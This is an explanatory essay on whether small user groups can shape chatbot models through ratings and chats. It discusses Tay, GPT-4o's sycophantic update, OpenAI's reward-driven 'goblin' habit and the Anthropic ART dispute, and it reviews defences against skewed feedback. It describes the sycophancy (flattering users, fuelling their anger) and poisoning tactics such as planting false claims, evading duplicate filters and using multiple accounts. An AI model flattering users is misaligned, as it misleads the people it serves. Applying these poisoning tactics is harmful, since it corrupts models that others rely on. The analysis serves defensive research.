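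The tweets didn't express a consistent view, since Tay also wrote "i love feminism now". A Washington Post journalist suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun editing its output, because Tay gave several people almost identical replies rejecting Gamergate, an online campaign against feminists in the video-game world. A given tweet could therefore have come from a user dictating it, from something Tay had picked up from other users, or from an employee. Some users protested against the alleged editing under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

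Tay is good evidence that a coordinated group can get past a developer's safeguards, since Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but it is weak evidence that such a group can change how a model responds to other people. Hitler and feminism, which Tay posted about, also aren't niche topics. A group trying to alter ChatGPT or Claude would have to wait for the developer to train a new version.

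### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is much better evidence that users can affect a model's weights, because OpenAI confirmed that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

It is less clear how much of this the ratings caused. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the ratings alone could have had this effect without anyone measuring it. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the previous version, which shows that the update caused it but not which part of the update was responsible. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is clearer evidence on this point,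 because Meta compared versions that weighted the hearts differently.

OpenAI had probably used ratings before. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach models how to apply its rules for their behaviour. The company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This distinction matters for practical advice because a restorer can click thumbs-up seconds after reading about graphite grease but may need a year to find out whether the timer still runs.

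The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release, including offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) and an A/B test (a small trial with real users). Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test was partly circular because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups to judge whether the training had worked. This problem could be worse for questions about darkroom timers. If only restorers asked about timers during the test, a model that recommended grease would get better ratings than one that recommended oil. The restorers' influence would then count as an improvement in the test, however slightly it affected the overall score.

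Nothing suggests that a small group caused the sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each received only one answer a week and they rated 0.6% of them, as Google's developers did, OpenAI would have received three million ratings a week. To supply 1% of those, each of the eight restorers would have had to rate 3,750 answers a week. Habitual raters may have had more influence than other users, and OpenAI gave no figures on who supplied the ratings. But many people like answers that agree with them, so the model could have learned to flatter from the ratings of users in general.

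Sycophancy also differs from a belief about a particular topic. A sycophantic model might praise the restorers' use of grease and later praise a newcomer's plan to use oil. Sycophancy could still make the restorers' ratings more effective, because a model that readily agrees with them produces more answers favoring grease for them to reward.

### OpenAI's goblins

A stranger habit in OpenAI's later models shows in more detail how a reward's effect can spread. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin"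 by 52%. The words were appearing in metaphors, which didn't seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when they became much more common.

At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of them, "Nerdy", gave the model instructions to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. A Nerdy answer therefore contained, on average,

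(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as any other answer.

The instructions explain part of this, since a model told to be whimsical will probably use stranger images. To find out whether training had added to the effect, OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

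OpenAI describes a feedback loop that began with this reward. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which happened to mention goblins. Training made high-scoring answers more likely, so the model used the word "goblin" more often in later training answers. Those answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model use the word even more readily.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen, even if nobody intended it. Suppose 2 of every 100 playful answers mention a goblin, and a round of reinforcement learning raises that to 4. If the developer keeps the 10 highest-scoring answers out of 100 to train the next model, and all 4 goblin answers are among them, goblins would appear in 40% of the training examples, ten times the rate in the answers they were chosen from.

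Fine-tuning could also separate the goblin mentions from the Nerdy personality. During reinforcement learning, this reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. If OpenAI later used the same answers as fine-tuning examples without those instructions, the model would learn to mention goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI doesn't say whether its examples included the instructions.

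But the habit had already begun to spread during reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned the creatures with and without the Nerdy instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion as training continued. For example, if the rate in Nerdy answers rose from one goblin per 100 answers to one per 10, the rate in ordinary answers might have risen from one per 7,800 to nearly one per 780. One goblin in 780 answers is easy to overlook, but ChatGPT gave 39 times as many ordinary answers as Nerdy ones, so ordinary answers accounted for a third of all goblins.

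This resembles the worked example of preference tuning, in which the restorers' ratings multiplied the odds of a grease recommendation by about 58, regardless of the starting odds. If the odds rose similarly for questions in a newcomer's wording, the newcomer could get the restorers' advice.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward from training, but the habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures continued. GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy mode. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn with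 text characters and got something more like a goblin. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that removes this instruction so users can see the habit.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but not conclusive. The company doesn't report training a version without the Nerdy reward for comparison. Mentions of the creatures with and without the personality could have risen together because some other part of training encouraged both. Still, OpenAI has evidence beyond the timing, since it found a reward that favoured the creatures and training examples that contained them.

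The 2.5% figure is the Nerdy personality's share of the answers people received, but OpenAI doesn't give Nerdy's share of the training. OpenAI, not the people who chose Nerdy, designed the reward, and it didn't realise that the reward favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Users' complaints helped reveal the habit. The episode is evidence that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which a developer rewarded it, but not that a small community can decide what gets rewarded.

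In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, harmful encouragement reached only susceptible users, perhaps because other users' ratings counteracted it. OpenAI doesn't mention any reward that discouraged goblins in ordinary answers. If only the restorers rate answers about timers, the advice about grease could spread to newcomers in the same way. It also wouldn't have to spread as far, because the restorers and the newcomers are asking about the same spring.

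A developer would find the restorers' influence much harder to detect. "Goblin" rarely belongs in an answer about code, so a sudden increase in its use looks suspicious. OpenAI also looked at "frog" and found that most uses were legitimate, and almost every use of "grease" would look legitimate too.

### The dispute over a discovery

In 2026 a group of researchers worried that they had unintentionally influenced a model. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for gene editing. Researchers first noticed it as an unusual pattern of repeated DNA.

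According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. From these they picked 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system came from jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes. It combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the system ART and said its main function was still unknown.

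The New York Times reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also includes his account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds, from the same story, that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team hadn't published its findings, but it regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, and he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

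Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. That doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Anthropic's terms permit training on chats with the user's permission, but that doesn't show that the company trained this model on them.

Some accounts of the dispute go further than Mestre did. The headline of Martínez Ron (2026), *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, says that Mestre suspects AI of stealing his ideas. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his chats, and that he was giving up Claude despite the company's denial. CNN covered the dispute in October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery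 is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). According to Recul, Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding" but that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the company suggested.

Anthropic's own documents partly support this explanation. In the first phase, the agents searched without human intervention, but in the second, the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. People with that background could have influenced the result through their choice of enzyme family and the wording of the first prompt, even if they had never seen Mestre's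 work.

Anthropic's scientists also published evidence that Claude could have found the repeats without having read about this particular system. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. They also found signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. But the ability to recognise a pattern doesn't fully explain why an agent looked closely at one candidate out of thousands. Earlier training on related research, from published papers or from chats, could have affected that choice.

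Like the eight restorers, the Copenhagen team was a small group with detailed, unpublished knowledge of a subject on which little other text existed. But they may not have been the only ones. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Francisco, and the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers in the field "know about these systems".

If Anthropic had trained on the team's chats, the model could have learned the discovery even with the users' messages masked, because Claude's own replies can contain findings from a manuscript it helped draft. A few drafts would still be far less text than Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a claim, though the models in *LMEnt* learned some facts from a handful of mentions.

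Asking Claude about the nickname "jumbotrons", from a fresh account with web search off, could have helped settle the question. If Claude had linked the name to these enzymes before any news report mentioned it, the team's private material would have been a likely source. If Claude hadn't recognized the name, that would have proved much less, because a model can learn about a finding without remembering what its discoverers called it. The test is now less useful for new models, since they may learn the nickname from news coverage.

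Anthropic could still search the training data of the model it used, looking for "jumbotron" and, if Mestre provided copies of the team's drafts, for distinctive passages from them. Removing user IDs from chats wouldn't prevent such a search. Anthropic could also give the same task to an older model whose training ended before the team shared its work. If that model picked out the same repeats, the chats weren't necessary for the discovery. If it didn't, that wouldn't prove the chats were necessary, because the newer model might just be better at biology. The published accounts don't include either test, so they leave open whether the team's work influenced Claude. Anthropic's denial is the only direct statement about what went into the training.

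### How a community could document its influence

None of these four episodes is a documented case of a fan, hobby or activist community altering a commercial model's weights and so changing what the model says about that community's subject. Tay's attackers were an organised group, but it is unclear how much the bot learned from them. Users' ratings helped change GPT-4o, but not what it said about one community's subject.

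The restorers could test their influence without access to the training data. They would start with 20 parts that each have two correct names, one of which the current model nearly always uses, and pick ten of the parts at random. For a year, they would use their chats and ratings to promote the other name for each of those ten parts, without posting online about the names of any of the 20. When the developer released a new model, they would ask it about all 20 parts from new accounts with web search off.

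Suppose the new model has switched to the other name for six parts, and all six are among the ten that the restorers promoted. If their chats and ratings had no effect, the probability that all six would be in that group is

C(10, 6) / C(20, 6) = 210 / 38,760 ≈ 0.5%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. That would be good evidence that the restorers had changed the model, though it couldn't separate the effect of their ratings from that of their written messages. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the developer might not have used their chats at all. Names are also probably easier to change than advice about lubricants, since the model may have learned from other subjects that springs need oil.

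A developer could investigate the actual advice with the method OpenAI used for goblins. It would collect many answers to the same question about a mainspring, separate those that recommend grease from those that recommend oil, and check which reward signals score the grease answers higher. If only the signal from users' ratings did, the developer could count the accounts that rated answers about timers, provided it had kept a way to tell them apart. It could then train a model without those accounts' data and check whether it recommended oil.

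## Which safeguards have been tested

A developer can limit a small group's influence when it collects chats, turns ratings into rewards, trains the model, or is just about to release it. Researchers have tested methods for most of these stages, but usually for another purpose, such as protecting privacy or removing careless ratings. Nobody seems to have tested one against a group like the eight restorers, who are sincere, agree with one another, and have almost no competition from other users.

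### Caps, linked accounts and duplicates

The best evidence on how much a per-user cap reduces a model's performance comes from privacy research, which aims to stop models from revealing too much about any one person. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, on 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two emails and the busiest had written 5,049. The researchers took the same number of emails from every sender and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better.

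Perplexity was 23.0 with two emails per sender, 19.9 with five and 19.5 with ten. A cap of two therefore made the model's predictions worse, but raising the cap from five to ten helped little. The method was stricter than an ordinary cap because the researchers repeated emails from anyone who had written too few. This reduced the busiest sender's share of the data from 2% to about one part in 18,000. Because perplexity is an average, it can't show whether the cap removed a rare fact that only the busiest sender had written about.

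*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating training data privately, also finds that allowing more than one example per person is often better because it makes the dataset larger and possibly more varied.

Before imposing a cap, a developer could check where it would matter by calculating averages twice, once counting every case equally and once counting every annotator equally. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) does this, and the results differ by less than one point in each category. In the worked example on darkroom timers, grease has 60% support if each of the 1,000 ratings counts equally, but 2% if each of the 408 people does.

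A cap on ratings per account works only if each person has one account. A cap of five left the restorers with 40 ratings against 400, but they could regain a majority by opening 81 accounts, about ten each. To prevent this, developers must detect linked accounts, such as by comparing devices, payment details, internet addresses or writing habits. There doesn't seem to be a public test of how well this works on chatbot feedback. The researchers who merged WildChat addresses that sent nearly identical prompts used a simple version of it, but could not confirm which addresses belonged to the same person.

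Linking accounts by mistake can also do harm. Suppose the eight are right about grease and the other 400 people are guessing. With a cap of five ratings per person, the eight's 40 ratings lead the model to recommend grease 86% of the time. If the developer mistakes them for one person because they share a forum, a vocabulary and an opinion, only five of those ratings remain and the figure falls to 56%.

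Removing near-duplicates catches scripts and templates, such as the repetitive fiction prompts in WildChat, but it is easy to evade. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the researchers planted false claims by telling the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers. Using several versions of that instruction instead of one made no significant difference in multiple-choice tests and worked slightly better on open questions. An attacker can therefore reword the prompt to get past a duplicate filter without weakening the attack.

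A stricter filter that also removes paraphrases could help the restorers. Newcomers tend to ask short, similar questions, while restorers describe particular springs and repairs. If the filter cut the newcomers' 400 chats to 50 and left the restorers' 600 alone, the restorers' share would rise from 60% to 92%.

### Deciding which raters to trust

A developer can try to work out which users are reliable instead of limiting everyone equally. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several ways to do this at Meta. They trained a small model to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Half were helpers, who always labelled correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

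The most successful method trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels in the rest. It discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed any remaining labels that disagreed. This cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Removing individual labels without considering who had supplied them cut it only to 19%. However, only 54% of the examples the first method removed were ones it should have removed. When all the users were helpers, that method raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

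The safeguard raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. One likely reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages for the model to learn from.

The restorers could cause the same failure without any malice. A model trained on the timer ratings would predict a preference for grease, because 60% of them favour it. The other 400 people's ratings would contradict that prediction, so the method would remove the ratings for oil.

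Ju and colleagues also checked 527 real messages sent to BlenderBot 3, and judging users by their whole record again worked better than judging each message separately. But they were looking for poor-quality messages, such as rude or nonsensical ones, and a restorer's messages about grease are neither rude nor nonsensical.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to detect careless users. Their chatbot shows two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Someone who reads both should choose the stronger model's answer more often than someone who clicks at random. They assume that

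P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + *η* × (*μ* − ½)

where *μ* is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The developer estimates *η* from each user's record and drops the users with the lowest values.

In a test on 400 simulated users with 50 ratings each, filtering out the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points.

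This filter could mistake a restorer for a careless user. In one of the study's model pairs, *μ* was 0.74, so an attentive user with 75 ratings would choose the stronger model about 55 times. If both models recommend grease equally often, a restorer who always chooses the answer that recommends it would choose the stronger model only 37 or 38 times. The restorer's *η* would then be zero, the same as for someone clicking at random. Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, yet their main analysis assumes that the stronger model wins equally often for everyone. Where that isn't true, they suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

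A small set of trusted ratings gives a developer something firmer to compare users with. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use one to estimate two error rates for each answer: *p*, the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-down, and *q*, the chance that a bad answer gets a thumbs-up. They look for error rates that make the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers. The correction is

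true approval = (observed approval − *q*) / (1 − *p* − *q*)

Suppose 90% of the ratings on answers recommending grease are thumbs-up. If users reject 10% of good answers and approve 10% of bad ones, the true approval is 0.8/0.8, or 100%. If they never reject a good answer but approve 90% of bad ones, the true approval is 0/0.1, or zero. The same ratings can therefore count as full support for grease or none, depending on the error rates estimated from trusted ratings of similar answers.

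Pan and colleagues treated 5% of the training ratings in three public datasets as trusted and used a program to flip some of the rest at random, with some answers more likely to be flipped than others. In the dataset with the best results, their reward model explained 80% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 65% without correction and 77% for the best competing method. But the errors were random, so the test did not simulate raters with consistent opinions.

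*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses real human preferences to test a way of giving some training examples more weight than others. But its examples don't include the rater's identity, so a developer couldn't use them to tell whether a few people dominate a topic.

Trusted ratings also take time and money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 ratings a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those prices, checking 5% of the ten million ratings in the worked example would cost $50,000 to $350,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but a team of this size would need three to five years to do the checking. A random 5% would include about 50 of the timer ratings, and an annotator who knew nothing about timers couldn't judge them.

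### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can sometimes gain influence by misrepresenting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that also works with timers. A restorer cares only about how strongly an answer recommends grease, and a newcomer only about how short it is. Answer A scores 0.5 for both grease and brevity, while answer B scores 0.75 for grease and zero for brevity.

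If both people rate honestly, A wins 1 to 0.75. If the restorer pretends to dislike short answers as much as he likes grease, his score for A falls to zero, which lowers A's total to 0.5, and B wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that removes every incentive for raters to misreport achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters. Their proof uses a theorem about voting, under which such a method must either follow one rater's wishes or choose between two fixed outcomes.

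One proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer. Exaggerating an already high score doesn't move the median, so raters gain little from it. The main results are mathematical and assume that everyone rates the same number of examples. The guarantee becomes stronger as each person supplies more ratings, so it is weaker when 400 people have rated only one timer answer each.

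A median would stop the eight restorers from outvoting 400 people who prefer oil, because it counts people rather than ratings. It wouldn't help if the restorers were the only raters. Making honesty the best strategy doesn't protect against people who are sincerely mistaken, and the restorers have no need to exaggerate because their honest ratings already favour grease.

### Limits during training

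A developer can keep all the ratings but give them less weight relative to other rewards. Meta tested this on real users with heart reactions, and a lower weight produced a smaller change in tone. The experiment didn't test answers on niche topics, where even a small weight can decide the answer if no other reward favors one answer over another. OpenAI's repairs after the GPT-4o and goblin episodes didn't test this either, because they dealt with habits that appeared across many subjects.

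Another method limits how far each person's data can move the model. At every training step, Chua and colleagues' program picks a batch of users and, for each user, averages the changes their text would make to the model. It shrinks any average above a set size, then combines the averages. With ten emails per sender at each step and no added noise, perplexity was 18.6, better than the 19.5 they got by choosing ten emails per sender in advance. They think the program did better because it can draw on different emails at different steps.

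This looks like the most promising limit on individual users. A restorer with 75 chats could contribute the details in all of them without having 75 times the influence of someone with one chat. But like a cap, it doesn't help if nobody else talks about timers.

Differential privacy adds random noise to these limited changes, which formally guarantees a limit on each person's influence. The limit depends on a number called *ε*, and smaller values give more protection. If *ε* is 1, adding one person's data can multiply the probability of any particular training result by at most *e*, about 2.7, apart from a small allowance. For eight people together, the limit is *e*⁸, or nearly 3,000, so the guarantee rules out very little. In the Enron test, the noise also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 18.6 to 34.0.

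### Tests before release

Broad benchmarks would almost certainly miss a change in a model's advice on one rare subject. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the general-knowledge score barely changed even when the researchers wrote the planted answers themselves and the model repeated a false claim in 93% of its answers to open questions.

Larger tests have the same problem. Suppose a developer writes 10,000 questions, with topics in proportion to real traffic, so that one is about timers. If the new model gets that question wrong, its score falls by 0.01 percentage points, which is much less than the sampling error of about 0.46 points for a model that scores 70%.

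A developer could instead use its own records to choose what to test. It would find subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the ratings, ask the old and new models the same questions 20 times each, and have someone examine the largest changes. If the old model recommended grease in ten answers and the new one in all 20, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's check for goblins was similar, but a researcher had to notice the word first. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method that uses rating records. This method would also find only answers that had changed, and the changes could be errors or improvements.

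The tests of all these defences differ in what the defence had to withstand:

| Defence | Data | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions or limits per user | Real emails, mostly from a few heavy senders | Uneven contributions, with no disputed claim |
| Discarding users who disagree with a model | Real messages with simulated labels | Simulated trolls |
| Discarding inattentive users | Simulated users | Random clicking |
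| Correcting ratings with a trusted set | Public rating datasets | Random flips |
| Median of raters' preferences | None; mathematical proof | Strategic misreporting |
| Less weight on user reactions | Real chatbot users | Ordinary reactions, with no organised group |

The Enron test is the closest to the restorers' case, because its heavy contributors were real people writing sincerely. But it measured how well a model predicted emails in general, not whether the model gave one sender's belief as its answer.

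### When the small group is right

When real experts and mistaken enthusiasts leave the same ratings, a rule that uses only the ratings can't remove the enthusiasts' mistakes without also removing the experts' knowledge. A stricter cap or a better statistical filter doesn't solve this.

Capping the number of entries per person could be especially harmful for small languages. In the Aya project, Zulu and Sindhi each had one contributor, while English had 130. A cap of 100 entries per person would leave 100 entries in Zulu but up to 13,000 in English. It would remove some of the Zulu contributor's mistakes, but also most of the project's Zulu entries.

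One safeguard is to check users' claims against outside sources. This works best when there are many good sources, and niche topics rarely have them. The old repair leaflets recommend oil, so the restorers' claim that oil ruins the springs would fail a check against the leaflets even if it were true.

A disagreement with a source could still serve as a warning. The developer could train the model to answer that the leaflets recommend oil, but that some restorers report finding oiled springs gummed solid. That answer would be accurate whoever is right, and the newcomer would know about the dispute. But someone at the company would have to do this for each subject, and baseless rumours would get more attention than they deserve.

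Expert review is a better way to settle the question, if the developer can find an expert. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset called MultiPref, in which two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary annotators rate each pair of answers. There is no graduate degree in a niche topic such as darkroom timers. Recruiting experts can be hard even in established fields. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) left science out of its human evaluation because the subject required specialised knowledge.

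For timers, the developer could hire someone from a related trade, such as a clockmaker. A clockmaker who opened ten oiled timers would probably learn more about the grease than the developer could from another thousand ratings. This would be too slow and expensive to do for every subject, but it might be practical for the few where a small group has changed the model's answer and a mistake could do damage.

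### Keeping feedback local

A developer could also let the restorers change the answers they receive without changing everyone else's. Kumar and colleagues tested this for whole communities. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 Reddit communities and treated the comment with more upvotes in each pair as the preferred answer. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on these pairs, adding the community's name to the start of each question.

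People who knew the communities or had browsed them for a few minutes judged which of two answers would get more upvotes there. They chose the model trained with community names 46.5% of the time and one trained without them 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. In another test, GPT-4 judged the model's answers to be worse when the model was given the wrong community's name.

This study is more relevant to the restorers than tests with simulated trolls, because it used real communities with sincere preferences. But the researchers measured only whether answers suited a community, not whether they were true or whether outsiders were protected from them. Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, so the researchers had to treat each community as if its members all agreed. They also warn that such models could create echo chambers.

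Kumar and colleagues found that naming the community helped less when a model could already guess it from the question. This is a difficulty for darkroom timers, because hardly anyone except the restorers discusses mainspring grease. A newcomer's question about it might be enough to bring up the restorers' answer, even without the name. To separate the subject from the community, the developer would need ratings on it from outsiders, which it lacks.

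*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by storing each person's feedback separately. The program records the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, once during its first reply and again during a reply it gives after the user has asked for changes. It averages the differences over many conversations and adds a scaled version of that average to the model's internal activity when the same person asks something new. The model's weights never change, so one restorer's corrections can't affect a newcomer.

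The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. Another model, playing the same user, then compared answers on new subjects. The adjusted answers averaged 1605 on the Elo rating scale used in chess, against 1364 for the unadjusted ones, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. Adjustments made for a different user worked less well.

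Averaging over many subjects should capture lasting habits, such as a preference for short answers, better than it captures a single claim about springs. Wang and colleagues also warn that satisfying a user's preferences doesn't necessarily make answers more truthful. Personal adjustment seems clearly better than changing the shared model for matters of taste, such as using millimetres instead of inches. But for facts, if the restorers are right, they keep getting advice they already know, while the newcomer is still told to use oil.
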